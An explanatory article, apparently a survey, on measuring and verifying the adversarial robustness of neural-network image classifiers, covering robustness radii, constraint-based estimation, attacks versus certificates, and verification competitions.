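# Measuring and verifying the robustness of neural networks: constraint methods, safety verification, and the difficulty of object detectors

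## What does it mean for a network's answer to be stable in a region?

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, including untested ones. The property it studies most is robustness, which means that a small change to the input does not change the answer. Image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, are the usual test case because they often fail this requirement badly. The field grew out of the older practice of proving ordinary programs correct. Unlike in that practice, there is often no full specification to prove a network against, because, as Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. Robustness can be specified without such a definition, since it only requires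 that the answer stay the same for nearby inputs.

### Scores and margins

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a greyscale image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A very common choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive total unchanged (the ReLU is on) and replaces a negative one with zero (the ReLU is off). The rest of such a network only multiplies by constants and adds, so the output is a linear function of the input as long as no ReLU switches on or off. The network as a whole is therefore piecewise linear, and the pieces meet where a ReLU switches.

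The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and the answer changes when the margin falls below zero. Verifiers often build this comparison into the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes how one extra layer can subtract every class's score from that of the original answer, so that the network is robust if none of these differences is negative anywhere in the region.

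### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that imperceptible changes to pictures could make deep image classifiers err, and they named the altered pictures adversarial examples. The term means an input close to a correctly classified one that the network classifies differently. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard illustration, a photograph that the network labels "panda" and a second one that looks identical to a person but gets another label. People had already fooled simpler classifiers, but the 2013 result was surprising because the changes were so small. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace the practice back to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by editing the text of the e-mails.

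Years of work on defences have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists results for classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of networks built to resist attack. One classifier labelled 79.1% of a sample of 1,000 photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 53.1% when AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, could shift every colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. Another classifier's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 38.8%. The true accuracy under attack could be even lower, because a better set of attacks might succeed on images that survived AutoAttack.

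Ordinary testing tends to miss adversarial examples. Someone who looks for them can compute them easily, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that those with small perturbations rarely turn up by chance.

### The region and the robustness radius

The closeness of two inputs is usually measured by L∞ distance, the largest change made to any single input value. Albarghouthi gives the example of a handwritten 7 of 28 × 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1 that may change by at most 0.1. A slightly brighter 7 then counts as close, but the same 7 with a stray dot in the corner probably doesn't, because one pixel has changed a lot. L0 distance, another measure, counts how many pixels have changed, so under it the dot is a small change and the overall brightening is a very large one.

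The region of radius ε around an input contains every input within distance ε of it. With L∞ distance, this region is a box. Part of the measure's appeal is that linear inequalities describe the box completely, though that does not by itself make it the right region to care about. The box holds far too many images to try one by one. Even if each of the 784 pixels in the image of the 7 could only stay the same or move one grey level up or down, there would be up to 3^784 versions of the image, a number with 375 digits.

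Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, start from a fixed input x\* and call the network f robust at x\* for a given ε if every x within L∞ distance ε gets the same label as x\*. They then define

ρ(f, x\*) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : f is not robust at x\* for ε }.

The paper calls ρ pointwise robustness; another name is the robustness radius. Informally, it is the distance from the input to its nearest adversarial example. The definition uses an infimum because a nearest misclassified point may not exist. If the label changes only just past a boundary, misclassified points can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary but not on it, and the infimum gives the distance to the boundary itself. The paper also turns this definition into a system of constraints for a solver.

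A large ρ means that the answer is stable, but it may still be wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network confidently mislabels a photograph, a proof of robustness guarantees only that it gives nearby images the same wrong label.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two ReLUs:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.5)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2 + 1)

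The margin is g = h2 − 4·h1, where h2 can be read as the score of the correct class and 4·h1 as the score of the only other class. At the input (0, 0), the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, so the margin is 1. How far can the inputs move before the answer changes?

Each ReLU is on or off, which makes four cases, and within each case g is an ordinary linear formula. Linear formulas are easy to deal with. If every input may move by up to t, the worst possible move lowers the margin by t times the sum of the coefficients' sizes. With h1 off and h2 on, the margin is 1 + x1 − x2. The coefficients add up to 2, so the margin reaches zero at t = 1/2, at the point (−0.5, 0.5). With both on,

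g = (x1 − x2 + 1) − 4·(x1 + x2 − 0.5) = 3 − 3·x1 − 5·x2.

Now the coefficients add up to 8, and the formula reaches zero at t = 3/8, at the point (0.375, 0.375). This result is valid only if both ReLUs are on at that point, and they are, because x1 + x2 is 0.75, above the 0.5 threshold for h1, and h2 equals 1. The two cases with h2 off require x2 to be at least x1 + 1, and no point closer than 0.5 satisfies this.

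| h1 | h2 | Margin g | Nearest point where g reaches zero | L∞ distance from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | on | 1 + x1 − x2 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| on | on | 3 − 3·x1 − 5·x2 | (0.375, 0.375) | 0.375 |
| off | off | 0 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| on | off | 2 − 4·x1 − 4·x2 | (−0.25, 0.75) | 0.75 |

The smallest distance is 0.375, so ρ = 0.375. The margin is 0.04 at (0.37, 0.37), just inside this distance, and −0.04 at (0.38, 0.38), just outside it.

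In the first row, h1 is off, so the margin equals h2. A ReLU's output cannot be negative, so the two scores tie at (−0.5, 0.5) but the rival never scores higher. Bastani and colleagues count a tie as reaching the other label, which makes 0.5 the right distance for this case. This convention does not affect ρ here, because the margin crosses zero at (0.375, 0.375).

Checking every case works for this network because two ReLUs make only four cases. Each further ReLU can double the number.

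### Bounds from above and from below

For larger networks, one can usually find only a lower and an upper bound on ρ, and the two bounds come from quite different methods.

The upper bound on ρ comes from an attack, which is a search for adversarial examples. Suppose an attack on the small network tries (0.4, 0.4). The margin there is −0.2, so ρ is at most 0.4, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once. A failed attack doesn't prove that there are no adversarial examples. Many attacks follow the gradient, pushing each input in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. At (0, 0), where the margin is given by 1 + x1 − x2, this means decreasing x1 and increasing x2. Within the region of radius 0.4, the search ends at (−0.4, 0.4), where the margin is still 0.2, so it misses the adversarial example at (0.4, 0.4). Random guessing isn't much better. The misclassified inputs fill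 1/480 of that region, so a hundred random tries all miss them about four times out of five.

This also happens outside toy examples. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) examined the digit images on which a gradient attack did worst. They found that the gradient had at first led the attack away from the nearest adversarial example and into a worse local minimum.

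The lower bound on ρ needs a certificate, a proof that the answer holds on the whole region. A certificate for radius r shows that ρ is at least r. For a crude certificate on the small network, suppose neither input changes by more than t. Then h1 and h2 each change by at most 2t, so g changes by at most 2t + 4·2t = 10t. The margin starts at 1, so it cannot reach zero before t = 0.1. This is a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how much a function can amplify a change in its input. Brau and colleagues' tutorial is about networks designed to make such bounds useful. The bound here is valid but pessimistic, because it allows h1 to rise as fast as possible while h2 falls as fast as possible, even though these require x1 to move in opposite directions. Combined with the attack, it gives 0.1 ≤ ρ ≤ 0.4 without examining the separate cases.

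Carlini and colleagues measured how close a strong attack comes to finding the nearest adversarial example, using a digit classifier with fewer than a hundred hidden neurons. For each image and each wrong label, they started with a range from zero to the distance of the example the attack had found. They then used a verifier repeatedly to check whether anything lay closer, halving the range until it was narrower than 0.001. In the 38 of 90 trials that finished, the attack's examples lay at an average distance of 0.042, while the true minimum averaged 0.038. In many single cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than what the attack had found. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared attacks with certificates from relaxations, which replace the network's exact behaviour with a larger, simpler set containing it. On ten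 digit images, for networks trained in the normal way or on adversarial examples, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distance at which an attack succeeded. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is loose, but most of the gap between attacks and certificates in those years seems to have come from weak proofs rather than weak attacks.

One can also fix ε and look for the smallest margin in the region. Here too, the margin at any one point is an upper bound on this minimum, and a relaxation gives a lower bound. *E-Globe* (2026) tightens both bounds and stops early if the upper bound turns negative, which yields a counterexample, or the lower bound turns positive, which proves robustness.

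### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a region, or to find a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. For example, the network might be a digit classifier and the property its robustness around one image for a given ε. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an answer of "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

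The steep penalty makes sense because a claimed proof is much harder to check than a counterexample. A counterexample is a concrete input, so the organisers can check it by running the network on it. There is no equally quick test for a proof, so a user has to trust the verifier. A verifier deserves that trust if it is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it can settle every question, given enough time.

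Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. A program that runs an attack and declares the region safe whenever the attack fails always gives a verdict. Szász and colleagues observe that it is complete under their definition, which requires only that the program return "true" for every true property. It is also complete under the definition in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), which requires that a method never return "unknown" and never report a violation that doesn't exist. But it is unsound, because with the gradient attack above it would wrongly declare the small network safe at radius 0.4. Checking all four cases of the small network is both sound and complete, while the Lipschitz bound is only sound. At radius 0.2 the network is robust, but the bound allows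 the margin to fall by 2 from a starting value of 1, so it can't prove this.

### One input's surroundings, or all inputs

The radius ρ is specific to one input. The traditional measure of a classifier is its risk, the probability of a mistake averaged over all the images it is likely to receive. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) deliberately focused instead on whether an individual decision is safe. A certificate for one photograph therefore gives no guarantee about another.

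A region can be much larger than a small box around one input. Albarghouthi describes a collision-avoidance network for aircraft that scores each possible manoeuvre and picks the one with the lowest score. One property requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 whenever one's own aircraft is fast and the other is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, whatever the angles between them. Although this region is large, the property still applies to each input separately.

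Robustness everywhere is a different requirement because it compares pairs of inputs. Taken literally, it requires any two nearby inputs to get the same label. No classifier with a boundary between two classes can meet this requirement, because it gives different labels to some pairs of inputs at every distance, however small. For example, the small network labels (0.37, 0.37) and (0.38, 0.38) differently, though they are 0.01 apart. Researchers therefore use weaker requirements. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, require only that the scores of two nearby inputs differ by less than a set amount. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, require two nearby inputs to get the same label only where the network is highly confident about both.

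Even the weaker versions of global robustness are much harder to prove than robustness around one input. Both inputs in the pair can vary, so Katz and colleagues had to give their verifier two copies of the network. The wide range of inputs also leaves more ReLUs that could be either on or off. Their verifier could handle several hundred neurons when checking robustness around one input, but only a few dozen when checking the global property. According to Athavale and colleagues, earlier methods for proving confidence-based global robustness were limited to 15 ReLUs, while their own method can handle networks with 500.

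## How does the constraint method of Bastani and colleagues measure robustness?

The radius ρ describes a network's robustness around one input, but comparing two networks requires a figure for each network as a whole. In 2016 that figure usually came from an attack. Bastani and colleagues describe how researchers ran an attack on a network, added the resulting adversarial examples to the training images, trained the network further, and then ran the same attack again. If the attack succeeded less often, the researchers concluded that the new network was more robust.

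A network trained on adversarial examples from one attack may learn to resist only examples of that kind, while other adversarial examples remain as close as before. Bastani and colleagues call this overfitting, the usual word for a network doing well on its training images and badly on new ones. One of their cases is the 2015 paper that introduced the signed-gradient attack, which shifts every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. The paper showed that training on signed-gradient examples improved accuracy on such examples, but it did not test a more precise attack. Bastani and colleagues proposed estimating ρ itself for many inputs and comparing networks on those estimates.

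### Frequency and severity

They summarise ρ with two statistics. Both depend on a threshold ε, since a misclassified image that looks quite different from the original is no cause for concern. The adversarial frequency is the probability that an input has an adversarial example within the threshold:

φ(f, ε) = Pr[ ρ(f, x\*) ≤ ε ]

The adversarial severity is the average radius among those inputs only:

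μ(f, ε) = E[ ρ(f, x\*) | ρ(f, x\*) ≤ ε ]

For a set of test images, the frequency is the share of images with ρ ≤ ε, and the severity is the average ρ of those images. Suppose four images have radii of 6, 18, 30 and 45 grey levels on a scale from 0 to 255, and ε is 20. Two fall within the threshold, so the frequency is 50% and the severity is (6 + 18)/2 = 12.

A smaller severity number is worse, because smaller changes are enough to fool the network. The paper's wording can be confusing, since it uses "low" severity for the mild case, where the number is large. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency the more important statistic and use severity mainly to separate networks with similar frequencies.

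### The network as a system of constraints

Both statistics require ρ for every test image. To compute it, Bastani and colleagues write the network as a list of constraints, with a separate variable for every value that a layer produces. A layer that only multiplies and adds becomes a set of linear equations. A ReLU with input z and output h becomes an either-or:

(z < 0 and h = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and h = z)

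The last group of inequalities requires the score of a chosen wrong label to be at least as high as every other score. The paper proves that an input satisfies all the constraints exactly when the network gives it that label. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across an image, also become linear equations. Max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several values, become either-or constraints, as ReLUs do.

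For the small network of the previous section, where the scores are h2 for the correct class and 4·h1 for its rival, the list is short:

z1 = x1 + x2 − 0.5

z2 = x1 − x2 + 1

(z1 < 0 and h1 = 0) or (z1 ≥ 0 and h1 = z1)

(z2 < 0 and h2 = 0) or (z2 ≥ 0 and h2 = z2)

4·h1 ≥ h2

−t ≤ x1 ≤ t and −t ≤ x2 ≤ t

ρ is the smallest t for which all the constraints can hold at once, which is 0.375 here. With more than two classes, the method solves the problem once for each wrong label and takes the smallest answer.

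The either-or constraints make the problem hard to solve. Without them, every constraint would be linear and the allowed points would form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed points stays inside the set. Fast and reliable algorithms exist for such problems. An either-or constraint can make the set non-convex. For example, the points (1, −2) and (−2, 1) both satisfy "x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0", but the point halfway between them, (−0.5, −0.5), does not. Exact solvers can handle this by working through the cases, but a large network has too many cases, and Bastani and colleagues wanted an answer for thousands of images.

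### Keeping the case that holds at the input

Their way out is to keep only half of each either-or. They run the network on x\*, note which ReLUs are on and which are off, and require all of them to stay that way. If z\* is a ReLU's input when the network processes x\*, its constraint becomes

z ≤ 0 and h = 0, if z\* ≤ 0

z ≥ 0 and h = z, if z\* > 0

(The preprint swaps the two equalities in this formula, which would make a ReLU that is off pass its input through. The form above is the one that agrees with the definition of a ReLU and with the rest of the paper.)

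Only linear constraints joined by "and" remain. They limit the search to inputs in the linear piece of the network that contains x\*, and finding the nearest one with the wrong label is a linear program, which standard software solves routinely. Bastani and colleagues call this step a convex restriction and describe it as roughly the opposite of a relaxation, since it removes some of the network's behaviour instead of adding to it. Any point it returns therefore really is mislabelled by the network, but a nearer mislabelled point may lie outside the piece.

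This happens in the small network. At (0, 0), h1 is off and h2 is on, and the restriction keeps them that way. The rival can then only tie with the correct class, and the nearest tie is at (−0.5, 0.5), so the method returns 0.5. Reaching the true nearest point, (0.375, 0.375), requires switching h1 on, which the restriction rules out, so the method's answer is a third too large.

Sometimes the restricted problem has no solution, because the wrong label's score is never high enough inside the linear piece. In the small network, the method would find no solution if the wrong label's score had to exceed the correct label's by any positive amount.

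### Two shortcuts

A linear program for an image classifier contains an inequality for every ReLU, but most of these inequalities don't affect the solution. Bastani and colleagues therefore start with only the equations, solve the program, add the inequalities that the solution violates, and repeat until the solution violates none. This final solution is also optimal for the full program, because leaving out constraints can never raise the minimum.

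In the small network, the first solution is (0, 0) itself, at distance 0. It violates only the requirement that the rival class's score be at least as high as the correct class's. Adding that inequality moves the solution to (−0.5, 0.5), where both ReLU inequalities already hold, so the search stops without adding either. On a real digit classifier, this shortcut reduced the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

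The other shortcut, which does affect the answer, is to try only the label with the second-highest score at x\* instead of every wrong label. With ten classes, this means one linear program per image instead of nine. But a label with a lower score may catch up with the top label after a smaller change to the image. The method then overestimates ρ, even if the linear piece contains the nearest adversarial example.

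The restriction and the single target can only raise the estimate of ρ. Some images whose true radius is below ε therefore get an estimate above it, which makes the estimated frequency too low. In the small network with ε = 0.4, the method counts (0, 0) as robust although an adversarial example lies within the threshold. The estimated severity can be too low or too high. If ε = 20 and two images have true radii of 10 and 19, the true severity is 14.5. If the method returns 10 and 21, the second image is excluded and the estimated severity is 10. If it returns 12 and 19, the estimated severity is 15.5.

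So although it uses a constraint solver, the method belongs with the attacks and issues no certificate.

### Is the linear piece a good place to look?

Bastani and colleagues chose the linear piece around x\* partly for convenience and partly because of a popular explanation that adversarial examples arise from networks being too linear. If that explanation is right, adversarial examples should be most common in this piece.

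Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption behind this explanation. They developed a method for finding every point along a straight line where a network switches from one linear piece to another, and applied it to lines from an image to a misclassified version produced by the signed-gradient attack. These lines typically crossed many pieces. In networks with ordinary training, they tended to cross more pieces than lines in random directions did. The pieces also differed greatly, as the gradient along the line differed from its value at the original image by more than 250% on average.

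This undercuts the reason given for the choice, but the image's own linear piece could still contain a closer adversarial example, because the signed-gradient attack takes one large step and doesn't look for the nearest one. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) reports that this piece does contain the nearest one in some cases. In the other cases, a search restricted to the piece can't detect that it has missed a closer example.

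To fix this, they solve the same kind of problem on many pieces. The attack first solves it on the image's own piece. It then picks random points near the best adversarial examples found so far and solves the problem again on each point's piece. With their settings, it visits at most 1,531 pieces per image. In the small network, one well-placed random point such as (0.3, 0.3) would be enough, because both ReLUs are on there and the nearest misclassified point in that piece is at the true distance, 0.375.

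The linear piece can also provide a lower bound, which Bastani and colleagues did not compute. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) compares the distance to the edge of the piece with the distance to the nearest label change inside it. If the label change is nearer, its distance is exactly ρ. Otherwise ρ lies between the two distances. From (0, 0) in the small network, the edge of the piece is 0.25 away and the nearest label change inside it is 0.5 away, so 0.25 ≤ ρ ≤ 0.5. The piece across that edge contains (0.375, 0.375), and since the next edge is 0.5 away, no label change can be nearer than that point. For large networks the lower bound is probably very small, given how many pieces Sotoudeh and Thakur found between an image and its misclassified version.

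### The experiments on handwritten digits

Bastani and colleagues tested the method on LeNet, a small convolutional network, after replacing its activation functions with ReLUs. They used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They set ε to 20 grey levels out of 255.

As a baseline, Bastani and colleagues used the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which uses a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS. The attack minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change to the image and the network's error with respect to a chosen wrong label, and searches for the weight that gives the smallest successful change. Both methods targeted the label the network ranked second, and they took about the same time. Bastani and colleagues left out the signed-gradient attack because it found only one adversarial example among all 10,000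 test images.

To fine-tune LeNet, Bastani and colleagues computed adversarial examples for the training images, added them to the training set and trained the network further at a reduced learning rate. They did this for one or two rounds, separately with the baseline's examples and with those from their own method.

| Network | Accuracy | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by constraints | Severity by L-BFGS | Severity by constraints |
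|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| L-BFGS examples, 1 round | 99.14% | 1.02% | 6.89% | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| L-BFGS examples, 2 rounds | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Constraint examples, 1 round | 99.17% | 1.18% | 5.40% | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| Constraint examples, 2 rounds | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

On the original network, the estimated frequency is 1.32% with L-BFGS and 7.15% with the constraint method. Neither method can report an adversarial example that doesn't exist, so both figures are lower bounds. The higher one is therefore closer to the true frequency, though the experiment doesn't show how close.

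The rows for fine-tuning on L-BFGS examples show the overfitting. Two rounds reduced the share of vulnerable images by a quarter when measured with L-BFGS, from 1.32% to 0.99%, but only from 7.15% to 6.97% when measured with the constraint method. Testing with L-BFGS alone would have greatly overstated the gain in robustness.

Fine-tuning on examples from the constraint method reduced the frequency by 30%, to 5.03%. But that figure was measured with the same method that supplied the training examples, a practice Bastani and colleagues object to. Measuring their network with L-BFGS is fairer, and by that measure the frequency fell by 15%, from 1.32% to 1.12%. This is still much more than the 2.5% reduction in the reverse test, which used the constraint method to measure the baseline's network.

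Pixel values are whole numbers, and rounding an adversarial image can restore the correct label. To prevent this, Bastani and colleagues required the wrong label to win by a set margin. They used a margin of 3.0 for their own fine-tuning examples but only 0.15 for the baseline's, because the baseline found far fewer examples with a stricter requirement. Some of the difference between the two fine-tuned networks may therefore come from how confidently the original network misclassified their training examples, rather than from how the search found them.

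### Why severity got worse

After two rounds of fine-tuning on examples the constraint method generated, frequency improved but severity worsened, falling from 12.4 to 11.7. This can happen even if no image becomes less robust, because severity is averaged only over the images within the threshold, and fine-tuning changes which images those are.

In the earlier example, the four images have radii 6, 18, 30 and 45. If fine-tuning raises the 18 to 22, the frequency drops from 50% to 25%. Only the image at 6 is still within the threshold, so the severity drops from 12 to 6, even though one image improved and the others stayed the same.

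The numbers for LeNet fit this explanation. Among 10,000 test images, the frequencies correspond to 715 vulnerable images before fine-tuning and 503 after. If those 503 kept their old radii, the 212 that left the group must have had an average radius of about 14. The images nearest the threshold were quite plausibly the easiest to push across it. We can't rule out from the averages alone that some images did get worse. Comparing severities is informative only when the frequencies are close.

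### A larger network

To show that the method scales, Bastani and colleagues applied it to a 23-layer network called network-in-network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image took 10 to 15 seconds. The network labelled 91.31% of the test images correctly, but the frequency was 61.5%, meaning that most photographs had an adversarial example within the threshold. The severity was 2.82, so the adversarial example was typically about three steps out of 255 away from the photograph. Because the method underestimates frequency, the true frequency was at least 61.5%.

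One round of fine-tuning lowered the frequency to 59.6% and raised the severity to 3.88, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The network remained very easy to fool, and Bastani and colleagues concluded that a substantial improvement would need new techniques.

### How close do attacks come to the true distance?

The experiments on LeNet rank two attacks but don't compare either with the true ρ. Exact solvers have since made that comparison possible for small networks.

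Croce and Hein compared the distances found by L-BFGS and other attacks with the true minimum on two tiny digit classifiers, with 50 and 65 hidden neurons. They measured L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, for the first 50 MNIST test images. On the smaller network, L-BFGS distances were 27% too large on average and more than twice the true minimum in the worst case. On the other network, the average excess was under 2%, but the worst case was still 35%. An attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017 gave more consistent results across the two networks, with average excesses of 3% and 7% and worst cases of about 45%. Croce and Hein's own search through many linear pieces matched the exact minimum on all 50 images for both networks. It took at most about two seconds per image, while their version of the exact method took over a thousand.

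Carlini and colleagues also used the previous section's comparison of an attack with exact L∞ distances to test for overfitting. They trained a second copy of their network on examples from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps and moves back to the edge of the region whenever a step leaves it. On the 35 trials that the exact solver finished for both networks, the average true distance roughly quadrupled, from 0.039 to 0.165. This gain holds against every possible attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack also came about equally close to the exact minimum on both networks, which would be unexpected if the retrained network had merely learned to resist attacks.

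Training on an attack's examples therefore doesn't always overfit to that attack. The relevant difference may be that PGD is a stronger attack than L-BFGS was in the LeNet experiment, but the two experiments also differ in nearly everything else. In 7 of the 35 trials, though, the retrained network had a closer adversarial example than the original network, by 12.8% on average. An average over all the trials can conceal this kind of deterioration in individual images.

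The largest comparison is in Marro and Lombardi's *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023). They ran six attacks plus random noise on about 2,200 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, kept the nearest adversarial example found for each image, and compared its L∞ distance with the exact minimum. The distance found was too large by 4.09% on average for MNIST and 2.21% for CIFAR-10. For 98% of the CIFAR-10 images, the error was less than 1/255 of the pixel range, the smallest change an ordinary image file can represent. A straight-line formula could also predict the exact minimum very well from the distance the attacks found.

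These figures probably make the attacks look slightly better than they are. Marro and Lombardi had to leave out the cases that the exact solver did not finish (12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10), and these may not be typical. Their networks were also small, with at most about 80,000 weights. Even those with ordinary training labelled only about half of the CIFAR-10 images correctly.

### Small errors in distance, larger errors in frequency

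Overestimating ρ by a few per cent does little harm in itself. But frequency depends on which side of ε each image falls, so if many images have radii just below ε, a small overestimate can leave a good share of them uncounted.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured this effect with an exact solver. They use the share of test images that keep the correct label throughout the region, a statistic they credit to Bastani and colleagues. The remaining share is the adversarial error, which, unlike adversarial frequency, also includes images that the network misclassifies before any change. The rows below show four classifiers of digits with the same design, all with training meant to make them robust. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out the images misclassified before any change.

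| ε (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Ordinary test error | Adversarial error found by PGD | Exact adversarial error | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

Of the images that the network labelled correctly and that had an adversarial example in the region, PGD missed about one in nine at ε = 0.1 and more than two in five at ε = 0.4. Its overall figure at ε = 0.1 was closer to the truth, at 4.11% against 4.38%, because nearly half of that 4.38% consists of ordinary mistakes, which require no attack. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to fail when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the region, as one would expect if few adversarial examples are then within reach.

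The result also depends on the attack. Tjeng and colleagues tested PGD alone, whereas Marro and Lombardi took the best result from several attacks, since one can succeed where another fails.

### Broken defences

These errors are small compared with those that arose when researchers designed defences against particular attacks. A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker without moving the adversarial examples any further from the original inputs. Standard attacks then fail, and the network looks robust until someone adapts an attack to it. Carlini and colleagues noted that researchers had already broken over half of the defences in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Marro and Lombardi list further cases up to 2022.

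They also offer a theoretical reason for the pattern. In the worst case, finding an adversarial example for a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means no fast algorithm for it is known. Under a standard conjecture, finding weights that make the network robust around even a single input is harder still, and would remain hard even for someone who could solve every NP-complete problem instantly. These results concern the worst case, and the networks people actually train may be easier to defend, but the results are consistent with the attackers' record.

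Researchers responded by improving both their attacks and their rules for evaluating defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) set out principles for rigorous testing. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) extended Croce and Hein's search and reported that established attacks still overestimated the robustness of networks.

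### Evaluation by attack in 2025 and 2026

The usual test today is AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks used for the RobustBench figures. It largely removes the problem that Bastani and colleagues described, since researchers no longer choose the attack used to test their own defence. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that it has other weaknesses. One is that it tests at a single value of ε, although the ranking of defences depends on that value. Under L∞ distance, each of ten classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, moved by at least two places as ε varied.

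They recommend plotting the share of images that survive at each ε. Bastani and colleagues had published essentially the same curve in 2016, but inverted, because they plotted the number of test images with an estimated radius of at most ε.

Scionis and colleagues draw the curve using attacks that search for the nearest adversarial example instead of any example within a fixed distance. They use 17 classifiers to select a combination of attacks, limit how often it may query the network, and test it on 13 other classifiers. With the largest query budget, the combination's L∞ curve was at least as close as AutoAttack's to the best result of all the attacks together on 10 of the 13. The margins were small, and AutoAttack already scored above 98% by this measure on all 13. This is reassuring about AutoAttack only relative to other attacks, because the best result of the whole pool is still an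 upper bound on each radius. Scionis and colleagues had no exact distances for networks of this size to compare it with.

Unusual defences may still need an attack written specially for them, which takes expertise. The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write such attacks on their own against published image defences. Success is easy to score by measuring the defended network's accuracy on the altered images. As in 2016, a failed attack could mean either that the defence is robust or that the attack is too weak.

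Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that robustness to small, bounded changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour. Yet they treat image classifiers as the easy case, because an attacker has a clear goal, a limited region to search and a gradient to follow. None of these is readily available for language models, where people still find better attacks by hand than automated searches do.

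## How does the framework of Huang and colleagues search a region for errors?

Huang and colleagues wanted a search that, if it found no errors, would show that the region was safe. The search that Bastani and colleagues described in the same year could not do this because, to keep it fast, they stayed inside one linear piece of the network and left the rest of the region unchecked. Huang and colleagues replace the infinitely many points of a region with a finite grid, run the network on every grid point, and work out the conditions under which checking the grid is enough to verify the whole region. A program called DLV (Deep Learning Verification) carries out the search, but on images it takes shortcuts that their theorems do not cover.

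### A decision, a region and a set of allowed changes

For each decision, the user supplies an input and a region around it in which a person would give every point the same label. The network is safe for that input and region if it also gives every point the same label. When the region is a box of images, this is ordinary robustness. Who decides whether a person would label every point the same is a separate problem.

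The region may also lie in a hidden layer, which is any layer between the input and the output. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for an image, and a region in a hidden layer is a set of lists close to that activation. The region is safe if the remaining layers give every list in it the same label.

A manipulation is an operation that turns one activation into another. Huang and colleagues have in mind effects such as scratches, bad weather and odd camera angles, and they leave the choice of manipulations to the user. DLV uses much simpler manipulations, each of which adds a fixed step to some of the values, subtracts it from others and leaves the rest unchanged. With two values there are eight such manipulations, since each value can go up, go down or stay the same, and at least one has to change. Applying them repeatedly produces a grid.

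### When can a grid stand in for a region?

Every manipulation has a box with its start and end points at opposite corners. A set of manipulations is valid at a point if their boxes together surround it. In the plane, four diagonal steps are enough, because one box lies in each quadrant around the point. Steps to the upper right and lower right alone would leave the left side uncovered.

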